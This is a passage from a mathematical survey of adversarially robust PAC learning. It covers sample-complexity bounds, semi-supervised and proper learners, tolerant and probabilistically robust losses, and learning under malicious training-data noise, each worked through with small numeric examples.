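In 2022 the best general upper bounds on $\mathfrak{D}_{\mathcal{U}}$ were, up to logarithms, $d\,d^*$ and the VC dimension of the robust loss class. The 2022 paper conjectured a bound of order $d$, which Montasser confirmed in 2026. This bound follows because robust learning needs at least order $\mathfrak{D}_{\mathcal{U}}/\varepsilon$ examples, and bagging succeeds with order $d/\varepsilon$ examples at constant confidence.

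Another conjecture is that a simpler measure without orientations, the full-degree dimension, determines the sample complexity up to factors that depend only on $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$. The full-degree dimension is the largest $n$ for which there is a finite collection of data sets of size $n$ in which every data set has, for each of its $n$ examples, a neighbour that differs in that example. If the adversary cannot move any point, this is exactly the VC dimension. In September 2026, Hanneke and Shaeiri still listed the conjecture as an open problem.

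The 2022 paper also conjectures that a finite robust shattering dimension is not sufficient for robust learning. There should be examples in which this dimension stays below a fixed constant while $\mathfrak{D}_{\mathcal{U}}$ is arbitrarily large. The conjecture rests on an analogy with classification into more than two categories. Robust shattering requires a complete cube in the graph, like the one formed by the touching intervals, whereas the full-degree dimension accepts looser structures in which every vertex has a neighbour in each direction. For many categories, Brukhim and colleagues proved in 2022 that the measure based on looser structures determines learnability and the one based on cubes does not. The 2026 bounds do not decide the conjecture for robust learning, but they imply that any example with $\mathfrak{D}_{\mathcal{U}}\ge n$ must have a VC dimension of at least order $n$.

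### When most examples have no labels

The dimension $\mathrm{vc}_{\mathcal{U}}$, which measures the shattering of whole perturbation sets, is too weak a measure when the learner has only labeled examples. It is more useful when the learner also receives unlabeled examples from the same distribution, which are usually much cheaper to collect. *A Characterization of Semi-Supervised Adversarially Robust PAC Learnability* (Attias, Hanneke and Mansour, 2022) shows that in the realizable setting, $\mathrm{vc}_{\mathcal{U}}$ then determines the number of labeled examples needed, up to logarithmic factors. The number of unlabeled examples needed is the number of labeled examples that a fully supervised learner would need.

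The touching intervals show why this helps. With 1,000 pairs, a supervised learner needs on the order of $1{,}000/\varepsilon$ labeled examples. But the labels add no information, since a reading of 3 can only have label +1 and a reading of 4 only −1. The learner has to find out which reading of each pair occurs, and unlabeled examples show this just as well.

The general algorithm has four steps.

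1. Replace each classifier by its corrupted version, the one with the third output ⊥ that Cullina and colleagues used, but count only patterns of +1 and −1 when checking shattering. The VC dimension of the new class is then exactly $\mathrm{vc}_{\mathcal{U}}(\mathcal{H})$.
2. Use the labeled examples to learn this class with the ordinary loss, up to a risk of $\varepsilon/3$. The result, $h_1$, is usually right on unaltered points but may not be robust.
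3. Let $h_1$ label the unlabeled examples.
4. Run an agnostic robust learner on these and return its classifier $h_2$.

Step 3 mislabels about an $\varepsilon/3$ fraction of the points, so the best member of $\mathcal{H}$ has robust risk at most $\varepsilon/3$ with respect to the new labels. The learner in step 4 adds at most another $\varepsilon/3$, and returning to the true labels adds at most $\varepsilon/3$ more. The robust risk of $h_2$ is therefore at most $\varepsilon$.

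The numbers of labeled and unlabeled examples that suffice are, up to logarithmic factors,

$$m_{\text{labeled}}\approx\frac{\mathrm{vc}_{\mathcal{U}}(\mathcal{H})+\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon},\qquad m_{\text{unlabeled}}\approx\frac{d\,d^*+\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}.$$

In the second number, $d\,d^*$ drops to $d$ if step 4 uses the agnostic learner of Hanneke and Shaeiri, whose bound improves when the best classifier has a small robust risk. The first number cannot be much smaller, even with unlimited unlabeled data. The two numbers together must be at least of order $(\mathrm{rs}_{\mathcal{U}}(\mathcal{H})+\ln(1/\delta))/\varepsilon$, so unlabeled examples replace labeled ones but don't reduce the total. Attias and colleagues note that ordinary learning, by contrast, has no such gap between supervised and semi-supervised learning in the worst case.

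Unlabeled examples do not help proper learners either. In the class of VC dimension 1 on which they fail, every correct label is +1, so labels add no information. Proper learners would need to know exactly which points can occur. They could then discard every classifier that gives both labels within the perturbation set of one of those points, and run ordinary ERM on the rest.

In the agnostic setting, using fewer labels weakens the accuracy guarantee. If the best member of the class has robust risk $\eta$, a labeled sample of order $\mathrm{vc}_{\mathcal{U}}/\varepsilon^2$, up to logarithmic factors, guarantees only a robust risk of at most $3\eta+\varepsilon$. To guarantee $\eta+\varepsilon$, a learner needs at least order $\mathrm{rs}_{\mathcal{U}}/\varepsilon^2$ labeled examples, even if it knows the distribution of the points exactly. For some classes, no learner with only order $\mathrm{vc}_{\mathcal{U}}$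 labels can guarantee a factor below 3/2 on $\eta$. Attias and colleagues left open which factor between 3/2 and 3 is best.

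## Extra conditions and weaker demands that let a learner stay inside the class

The learners that succeed on every class of finite VC dimension return a vote among many classifiers, all of which must run on every input. A proper learner returns a single member of the class. Raman, Subedi and Tewari (2023), in *On Proper Learnability between Average- and Worst-case Robustness*, add that proper learning is usually simpler to implement and closer to the current practice of training a single network. Every proper learner fails on some class of VC dimension 1, so staying inside the class requires either an extra condition on the class or a weaker demand on the learner.

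### Classes that contain a stand-in for every vote

Voting would not be necessary if the class always had a member close enough to the vote. Hanneke and Shaeiri make this precise with the projection number $k_p$, a measure from ordinary learning. It is the smallest integer $k\ge2$ such that, for every finite list of classifiers from $\mathcal{H}$ (repeats allowed), some member of $\mathcal{H}$ agrees with the list's majority at every point where less than a fraction $1/k$ of the list disagrees with it.

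Cut-offs have $k_p=2$, because the majority vote of an odd number of cut-offs is the middle cut-off. With an even number, either of the two middle cut-offs agrees with the vote wherever there is no tie.

The three classifiers $A$, $B$ and $C$, which give −1 only at 2.1, 4.2 and 6.3 respectively, have $k_p=3$. Their vote is +1 everywhere, and at each of the three marks one classifier in three disagrees. For $k=2$, a stand-in would have to give +1 at all three marks, and none of the three classifiers does. For $k=3$, the classifier that occurs most often in a list can stand in for the list's vote. By the same reasoning, $k_p$ for $\mathcal{H}_{10}$ is 30,045,015, the number of classifiers in $\mathcal{H}_{10}$.

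The combined class, on which proper learners fail at every sample size, has no finite projection number. The list of all $N$ members of $\mathcal{H}_m$ is a counterexample for every $k<N$. All of them give +1 at the centres of $X_m$, and at each signature point only one of them gives −1, so a stand-in would have to give +1 at all these points. No member of the combined class does, because each member of $\mathcal{H}_m$ gives −1 at its own signature points and the members of other groups give −1 at the centres of $X_m$. Since $N$ grows without limit as $m$ grows, no $k$ works.

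If $k_p$ is finite, a proper learner succeeds for every perturbation map in the realizable setting, with

$$O\!\left(\frac{k_p\,d\log k_p+\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

examples. Like binomial bagging, the learner runs RERM on all subsets of the sample, but it returns the stand-in for the vote instead of the vote itself. Suppose that the stand-in trained without the $i$-th example is wrong at some point $z_i$ in $\mathcal{U}(x_i)$. Then at least a share $1/k_p$ of the classifiers trained without that example are wrong at $z_i$, where the proof for the vote had a share of $1/2$. The same counting argument still works with this smaller share, and it allows at most order $k_p\,d\log k_p$ leave-one-out mistakes.

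To get a guarantee that holds with high probability, the learner repeats this on prefixes of the sample of different lengths. It then picks on the order of $\ln(1/\delta)$ of the resulting hypotheses at random and keeps the one with the fewest robust errors on held-out examples. Combining the hypotheses by a vote would again produce a predictor outside the class.

This gives the optimal rate for cut-offs, but the bound is far too large to be useful for $\mathcal{H}_{10}$. By a union bound over the 30,045,015 members of $\mathcal{H}_{10}$, RERM reaches a robust risk of 5% with 95% confidence after 405 examples, whereas $k_p\ln(k_p)/\varepsilon$ is about ten billion. Proper robust learning also does not require a finite projection number, because that number depends only on the class, not on the adversary. For example, if the adversary cannot move any point, ERM learns the combined class even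 though $k_p$ is infinite.

In ordinary learning, this obstacle makes proper learners worse by at most the logarithmic factor mentioned earlier. *Proper Learning, Helly Number, and an Optimal SVM Bound* (2020) describes the obstacle using the hollow star number. This is the size of the largest finite set of labeled points that no member of the class fits, but that some member fits whichever single label is changed. The points 2.1, 4.2 and 6.3, all labeled +1, form such a set for $A$, $B$ and $C$. *On the Information Complexity of Proper Learners for VC Classes* (2020) recounts that for some classes with an infinite hollow star number, no proper learner can avoid the logarithmic factor.

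### Competing against a slightly larger radius

Instead of restricting the class, we can make the benchmark easier to match. Ashtiani and colleagues argue that users seldom know exactly how large a perturbation they should guard against, so it makes little sense to insist on the best possible risk for one exact radius. In their tolerant learning, the adversary can move a test point by up to $r$, but the learner competes with the best member of the class at the radius $(1+\beta)r$, where $\beta>0$ is the tolerance. With $R_r$ for the robust risk at radius $r$, the requirement is

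$$R_r(A(S))\le \inf_{h\in\mathcal{H}}R_{(1+\beta)r}(h)+\varepsilon$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$.

Suppose the test radius is 0.25 and the benchmark radius is 0.5. The mark of $C$ at 6.3 is 0.3 away from the reading 6, so the adversary cannot reach it. A proper learner can therefore return $C$ every time and make no robust errors on the three readings.

But *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance* proves that proper learning still fails for some class of VC dimension 1, for balls in any number of dimensions. Its construction gives each classifier its own prime number $p$. Near every centre $x_i$ where the classifier should fail, it gives −1 at the points

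$$x_i+\frac{r}{p},\quad x_i+\frac{r}{p^2},\quad x_i+\frac{r}{p^3},\;\dots$$

With $r=0.5$ and the primes 2, 3 and 5, the classifier $A$ would have marks at 2.25, 2.125, 2.0625 and so on, $B$ at about 4.167 and 4.056, and $C$ at 6.1 and 6.02. Powers of different primes are never equal, so no two classifiers share a mark and the VC dimension is 1. Every ball around $x_i$, however small, contains some of the marks. If the centres are far enough apart, each classifier has the same robust loss at the centres for the test radius as for the benchmark radius, so tolerance does not help the learner. The averaging argument against proper learners applies as before.

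The last step of the printed proof has a gap because it only pools the classifiers for all $m$. The 2019 proof closed the same gap by making every classifier fail at the centres of all other groups, and the same fix works here.

Tolerance allows learners that almost stay inside the class. RERM-and-Smooth, the simpler of the two in the 2025 paper, runs RERM once with the larger radius $(1+\beta)r$ to get a classifier $\hat{h}$. It then relabels every point $z$ with the majority label that $\hat{h}$ gives to points in the ball of radius $\beta r$ around $z$. In the counterexample, the marks near a centre have zero total length, so smoothing removes them and leaves +1 everywhere. The vote produced the same classifier from many runs of RERM.

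Smoothing works for every class of finite VC dimension in the realizable setting, which here means that some member of the class has zero robust risk at the larger radius.

1. Suppose the smoothed classifier is wrong at a point $z$ within distance $r$ of $x$. Then $\hat{h}$ is wrong on at least half of the small ball around $z$.
2. This small ball lies entirely inside the ball of radius $(1+\beta)r$ around $x$, and makes up a share $(\beta/(1+\beta))^q$ of its volume. The errors of $\hat{h}$ therefore fill at least half that share.
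3. By VC theory, the large ball contains a finite set of test points such that any member of $\mathcal{H}$ with errors on so large a share is wrong at one of them. Up to logarithms, $d\,(1+1/\beta)^q$ points are enough.
4. RERM made no errors in the large balls around the training examples, so it made none at their finite sets. For perturbation sets with $k$ points, the robust loss class has VC dimension of order $d\log k$, so $\hat{h}$ is also right at nearly all the finite sets of new examples. By steps 1 to 3, the smoothed classifier is then robustly right at radius $r$.

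The finite sets appear only in the proof, so the learner never has to find them. The second learner, RERM-and-Discretize, does use a finite set, a grid with a point within $\beta r$ of every point of the space. It runs RERM on the grid points in each large ball and gives every other point the label of its nearest grid point. This learner also works in the agnostic setting.

| Learner | Setting | Examples needed |
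|---|---|---|
| Perturb-and-smooth, 2023 | realizable | $d\,(1+1/\beta)^{O(q)}/\varepsilon$ |
| Compression-based learner, 2023 | agnostic | $d\,q\log(1+1/\beta)/\varepsilon^2$ |
| RERM-and-Smooth, 2025 | realizable | $d\,(\log d+q\log(1+1/\beta))/\varepsilon$ |
| RERM-and-Discretize, 2025 | both | $d\,q\,(\log(1+1/\beta)+\log q)$ over $\varepsilon$ or $\varepsilon^2$ |

The table leaves out constants, further logarithms and the term with $\ln(1/\delta)$. Perturb-and-smooth moves each training point at random, trains an ordinary learner on the result and smooths its output. Practitioners do something similar when they add noise to their data and average predictions over noisy copies. The bound for perturb-and-smooth grows exponentially with the number of coordinates, which rules it out for images. The other bounds grow roughly in proportion to $q$. For the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR10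 image, with $d=1$, $\beta=0.1$ and $\varepsilon=0.05$, the expression for RERM-and-Smooth is still about 147,000.

Bagging now achieves order $(d+\ln(1/\delta))/\varepsilon$ without any tolerance, so allowing tolerance no longer reduces the number of examples needed. Its remaining advantage is a simpler algorithm, a single RERM run followed by smoothing.

A fully proper tolerant learner is possible if the classifiers have no isolated errors. Raman and colleagues require that whenever a classifier errs at a point in the smaller perturbation set, it also errs on a whole ball of a fixed size that contains the point and lies inside the larger set. RERM on the larger set then succeeds without smoothing, because finitely many test points are enough to detect every such error. Half-spaces with balls as perturbation sets meet this condition, since any point on one side of a boundary belongs to a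 small ball on the same side. The classifiers with signatures violate it at every mark.

### Ignoring rare perturbations

Smoothing removes marks that take up no volume. Another approach is to leave such marks out of the loss. Suppose the adversary, instead of searching for the worst point, draws a point $z$ at random from $\mathcal{U}(x)$. For a tolerance level $\rho$, the probabilistically robust loss is

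$$\ell^{\rho}(h;(x,y))=\mathbb{1}\Big[\Pr_{z}\big(h(z)\ne y\big)>\rho\Big].$$

With $\rho=0.1$, a classifier may be wrong on up to a tenth of the perturbations of $x$. In the original counterexample, every classifier has loss 0 at every centre of its own group, because isolated marks have probability zero.

Raman and colleagues prove, however, that for every $\rho$ with $0 \le \rho < 1$, some class of VC dimension at most 1 has no successful proper learner under this loss. The perturbation sets can even be ordinary balls with uniformly distributed perturbations. The proof brings every classifier exactly to the permitted limit and then pushes some just over it.

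The readings are again 2, 4 and 6, with radius 0.5 and $\rho=0.1$. All three classifiers give −1 from 1.5 to 1.6, from 3.5 to 3.6 and from 5.5 to 5.6, which makes them wrong on 10% of each interval. $A$ also gives −1 from 2.10 to 2.11, $B$ from 4.20 to 4.21 and $C$ from 6.30 to 6.31.

| Classifier | Wrong around 2 | Wrong around 4 | Wrong around 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $A$ | 11% | 10% | 10% |
| $B$ | 10% | 11% | 10% |
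| $C$ | 10% | 10% | 11% |

$A$ has loss 1 only at the reading 2, $B$ only at 4 and $C$ only at 6, as in the original problem. The VC dimension stays at 1 because every classifier gives the shared regions the same label and the private regions do not overlap. For $m$ centres, the proof gives each classifier thin private regions around the centres where it is meant to fail, so that the loss class has VC dimension at least $m$.

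The difficulty comes from the jump at $\rho$, where a change of one percentage point in the error share raises the loss from 0 to 1. If the loss instead rises gradually, ordinary minimization over the class works. An example is

$$\min\!\left(\frac{\Pr_z(h(z)\ne y)}{0.2},\,1\right).$$

Under this loss, $A$ has loss 0.55 at the reading 2 and 0.50 at the other two, so returning the wrong classifier costs little. For any loss whose slope is at most $L$, the classifier with the lowest average loss on the sample comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best member after order

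$$\frac{d\,L^2\ln(L/\varepsilon)+\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

examples.

The proof uses Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the losses can match random signs on the sample. Because the slope is limited, we only need to study the average of $h$ over the perturbations. We can therefore fix one perturbation for each example, bound how well the class matches the signs at these fixed points, and then average over perturbations. At fixed points, the VC dimension limits the number of label patterns. The worst-case loss does not allow this order of steps, because its perturbation depends on the classifier.

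A gradual loss also helps when the learner competes with a stricter standard. Let $\rho^*<\rho$, and let the learner return the member $\hat{h}$ with the lowest empirical loss at level $\rho^*$. Consider a loss that is 0 up to an error share of $\rho^*$, rises in a straight line, and reaches 1 at $\rho$. It lies between the two threshold losses, and its slope is $1/(\rho-\rho^*)$. With $R^{\text{line}}$ for its risk, $h^*$ for the best member at level $\rho^*$, and enough examples for uniform convergence,

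$$R^{\rho}(\hat{h})\le R^{\text{line}}(\hat{h})\le \hat{R}^{\text{line}}(\hat{h})+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\le \hat{R}^{\rho^*}(\hat{h})+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\le \hat{R}^{\rho^*}(h^*)+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\le R^{\rho^*}(h^*)+\varepsilon.$$

The last step also relies on the empirical loss of the single classifier $h^*$ being close to its risk. For $\rho=0.1$ and the three classifiers in the table, this guarantee holds but is vacuous, because all three are wrong on at least 10% of each interval and so have risk 1 at any stricter level.

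The comparison is more useful when the benchmark is the worst-case robust risk. RERM then needs order

$$\frac{(d/\rho^2)\ln(1/(\rho\varepsilon))+\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

examples to guarantee $R^{\rho}(\hat{h})\le\inf_{h}R_{\mathcal{U}}(h)+\varepsilon$. The learner does not have to know how the random perturbations are distributed. Asking for correct labels on a larger share of them is expensive, though. With $d=1$ and $\varepsilon=\delta=0.05$, the formula gives about 213,000 for $\rho=0.1$ and 30 million for $\rho=0.01$.

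### Using the true label of the perturbed point

The losses above compare the prediction at the perturbed point with the label of the original one. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2019), in *Lower Bounds for Adversarially Robust PAC Learning*, study the alternative that Gourdeau and colleagues also used. If $c$ is the classifier that gives the correct labels, the adversary succeeds when it finds a $z$ in $\mathcal{U}(x)$ with

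$$h(z)\ne c(z)\qquad\text{instead of}\qquad h(z)\ne c(x).$$

In the instrument example, this definition fits a change in the patient's true level rather than a measurement error. The two definitions agree if the correct label never changes within $\mathcal{U}(x)$, but they differ near a true boundary. The table assumes readings spread evenly from 0 to 10, a true cut-off at 5 and a radius of 0.5.

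| Classifier | Ordinary risk | Risk with the original label | Risk with the perturbed point's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-off at 5 | 0 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Cut-off at 4.4 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.16 |

Under the new definition the true classifier always has zero risk, so every problem that is realizable in the ordinary sense is also robustly realizable. Even with this seemingly weaker demand, every proper learner still fails in the counterexample. The correct classifier there gives +1 throughout the perturbation sets of all centres that can occur, so the two definitions agree.

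Even learners that vote fail under the new definition. Suppose the readings 2, 4 and 6 are equally likely and the true classifier is $A$, $B$ or $C$, with marks at 2.1, 4.2 and 6.3 respectively. All three classifiers label every reading +1, so data cannot reveal which one is true. A classifier that gives +1 everywhere is wrong at the true mark, which the adversary can reach from one of the readings, so its risk is $1/3$. Any other choice of labels at the marks does worse on average over the three cases. Therefore no learner can guarantee a risk below $1/3$ for this class of three classifiers, which has VC dimension 1.

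Diochnos and colleagues show that a similar problem occurs on natural distributions. For half-spaces and Gaussian data in $q$ dimensions, the learner can need a number of examples exponential in $q$ even when perturbations are small compared with the length of a typical point. This is because in high dimensions, nearly every point is close to any region whose probability is not tiny. Suppose each coordinate has standard deviation 1 and $q=10{,}000$, so that a typical point has length 100. If a classifier errs on a region of probability 0.001, at least 99.9% of all points lie within 6.2 of that region. To be robust, the learner has to make the error region extremely small, which takes a huge number of examples.

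The paper also considers an adversary that first removes a very small fraction of the training examples and later perturbs the test points. For some classes of finite VC dimension, this adversary can raise the risk to nearly 1.

### When the adversary corrupts the training data

*Robust Learning with Optimal Error* studies several kinds of corruption, beginning with malicious noise. Each training example is clean with probability $1-\eta$, and with probability $\eta$ the adversary replaces it with a point and label of its choice. The adversary does not alter the test points, so the loss is ordinary.

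The learner may return a randomized classifier, which gives each point a probability of the label +1. The lowest error that a learner can guarantee is then about

$$\frac12\cdot\frac{\eta}{1-\eta},$$

half of what is possible with a fixed label for each point. The 2026 paper reaches this error with order $d/\varepsilon^2$ examples, up to an excess of $\varepsilon$, by choosing at random among majority votes of at most seven members of the class.

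Proper learners cannot match this, even if they choose at random among members of the class. The proof uses $k$ classifiers on $k$ points, where $c_i$ gives +1 at point $i$ and −1 at the others, with noise rate $\eta=1/k$.

1. Suppose the true classifier is $c_i$ and the clean data are spread evenly over the other $k-1$ points. All clean labels are then −1.
2. Whenever the adversary may replace an example, it inserts the point $i$ with label −1. The learner now sees all $k$ points equally often, always with label −1. The data look the same for every $i$.
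3. On average, the learner returns $c_j$ with some probability $w_j$, and these probabilities add up to 1. At least one of them, say $w_i$, is at most $1/k$. Let $c_i$ be the true classifier.
4. Every other $c_j$ errs at the point $j$, which has probability $1/(k-1)$ in the clean data. The expected error is therefore
$$\frac{1-w_i}{k-1}\ge\frac{1-1/k}{k-1}=\frac1k=\eta.$$

For $k=10$, a proper learner has an expected error of at least 0.10, while the optimal guarantee is about 0.056. In this example, the classifier that outputs −1 everywhere makes no errors. It is the majority vote of any three different members of the class, but it is not in the class itself.

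A second argument uses agnostic noise, in which the adversary changes only labels, and assumes the learner knows that all $k$ points are equally likely. The adversary changes the label of the marked point to −1, so the learner again sees only −1 labels. Any two different members of the class disagree at two points, so a proper learner has expected error of at least $2\eta(1-\eta)$ relative to the true classifier. For $k=10$ this is 0.18. The classifier that outputs −1 everywhere has error 0.10, which matches the optimal guarantee $\eta$.

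Under malicious noise, as with perturbed test points, the learner cannot tell which hypothesis has a harmless flaw, but staying inside the class raises the error much less. ERM is a proper learner, and it achieves an error of about $\eta/(1-\eta)$, twice the optimum, for every class of finite VC dimension.
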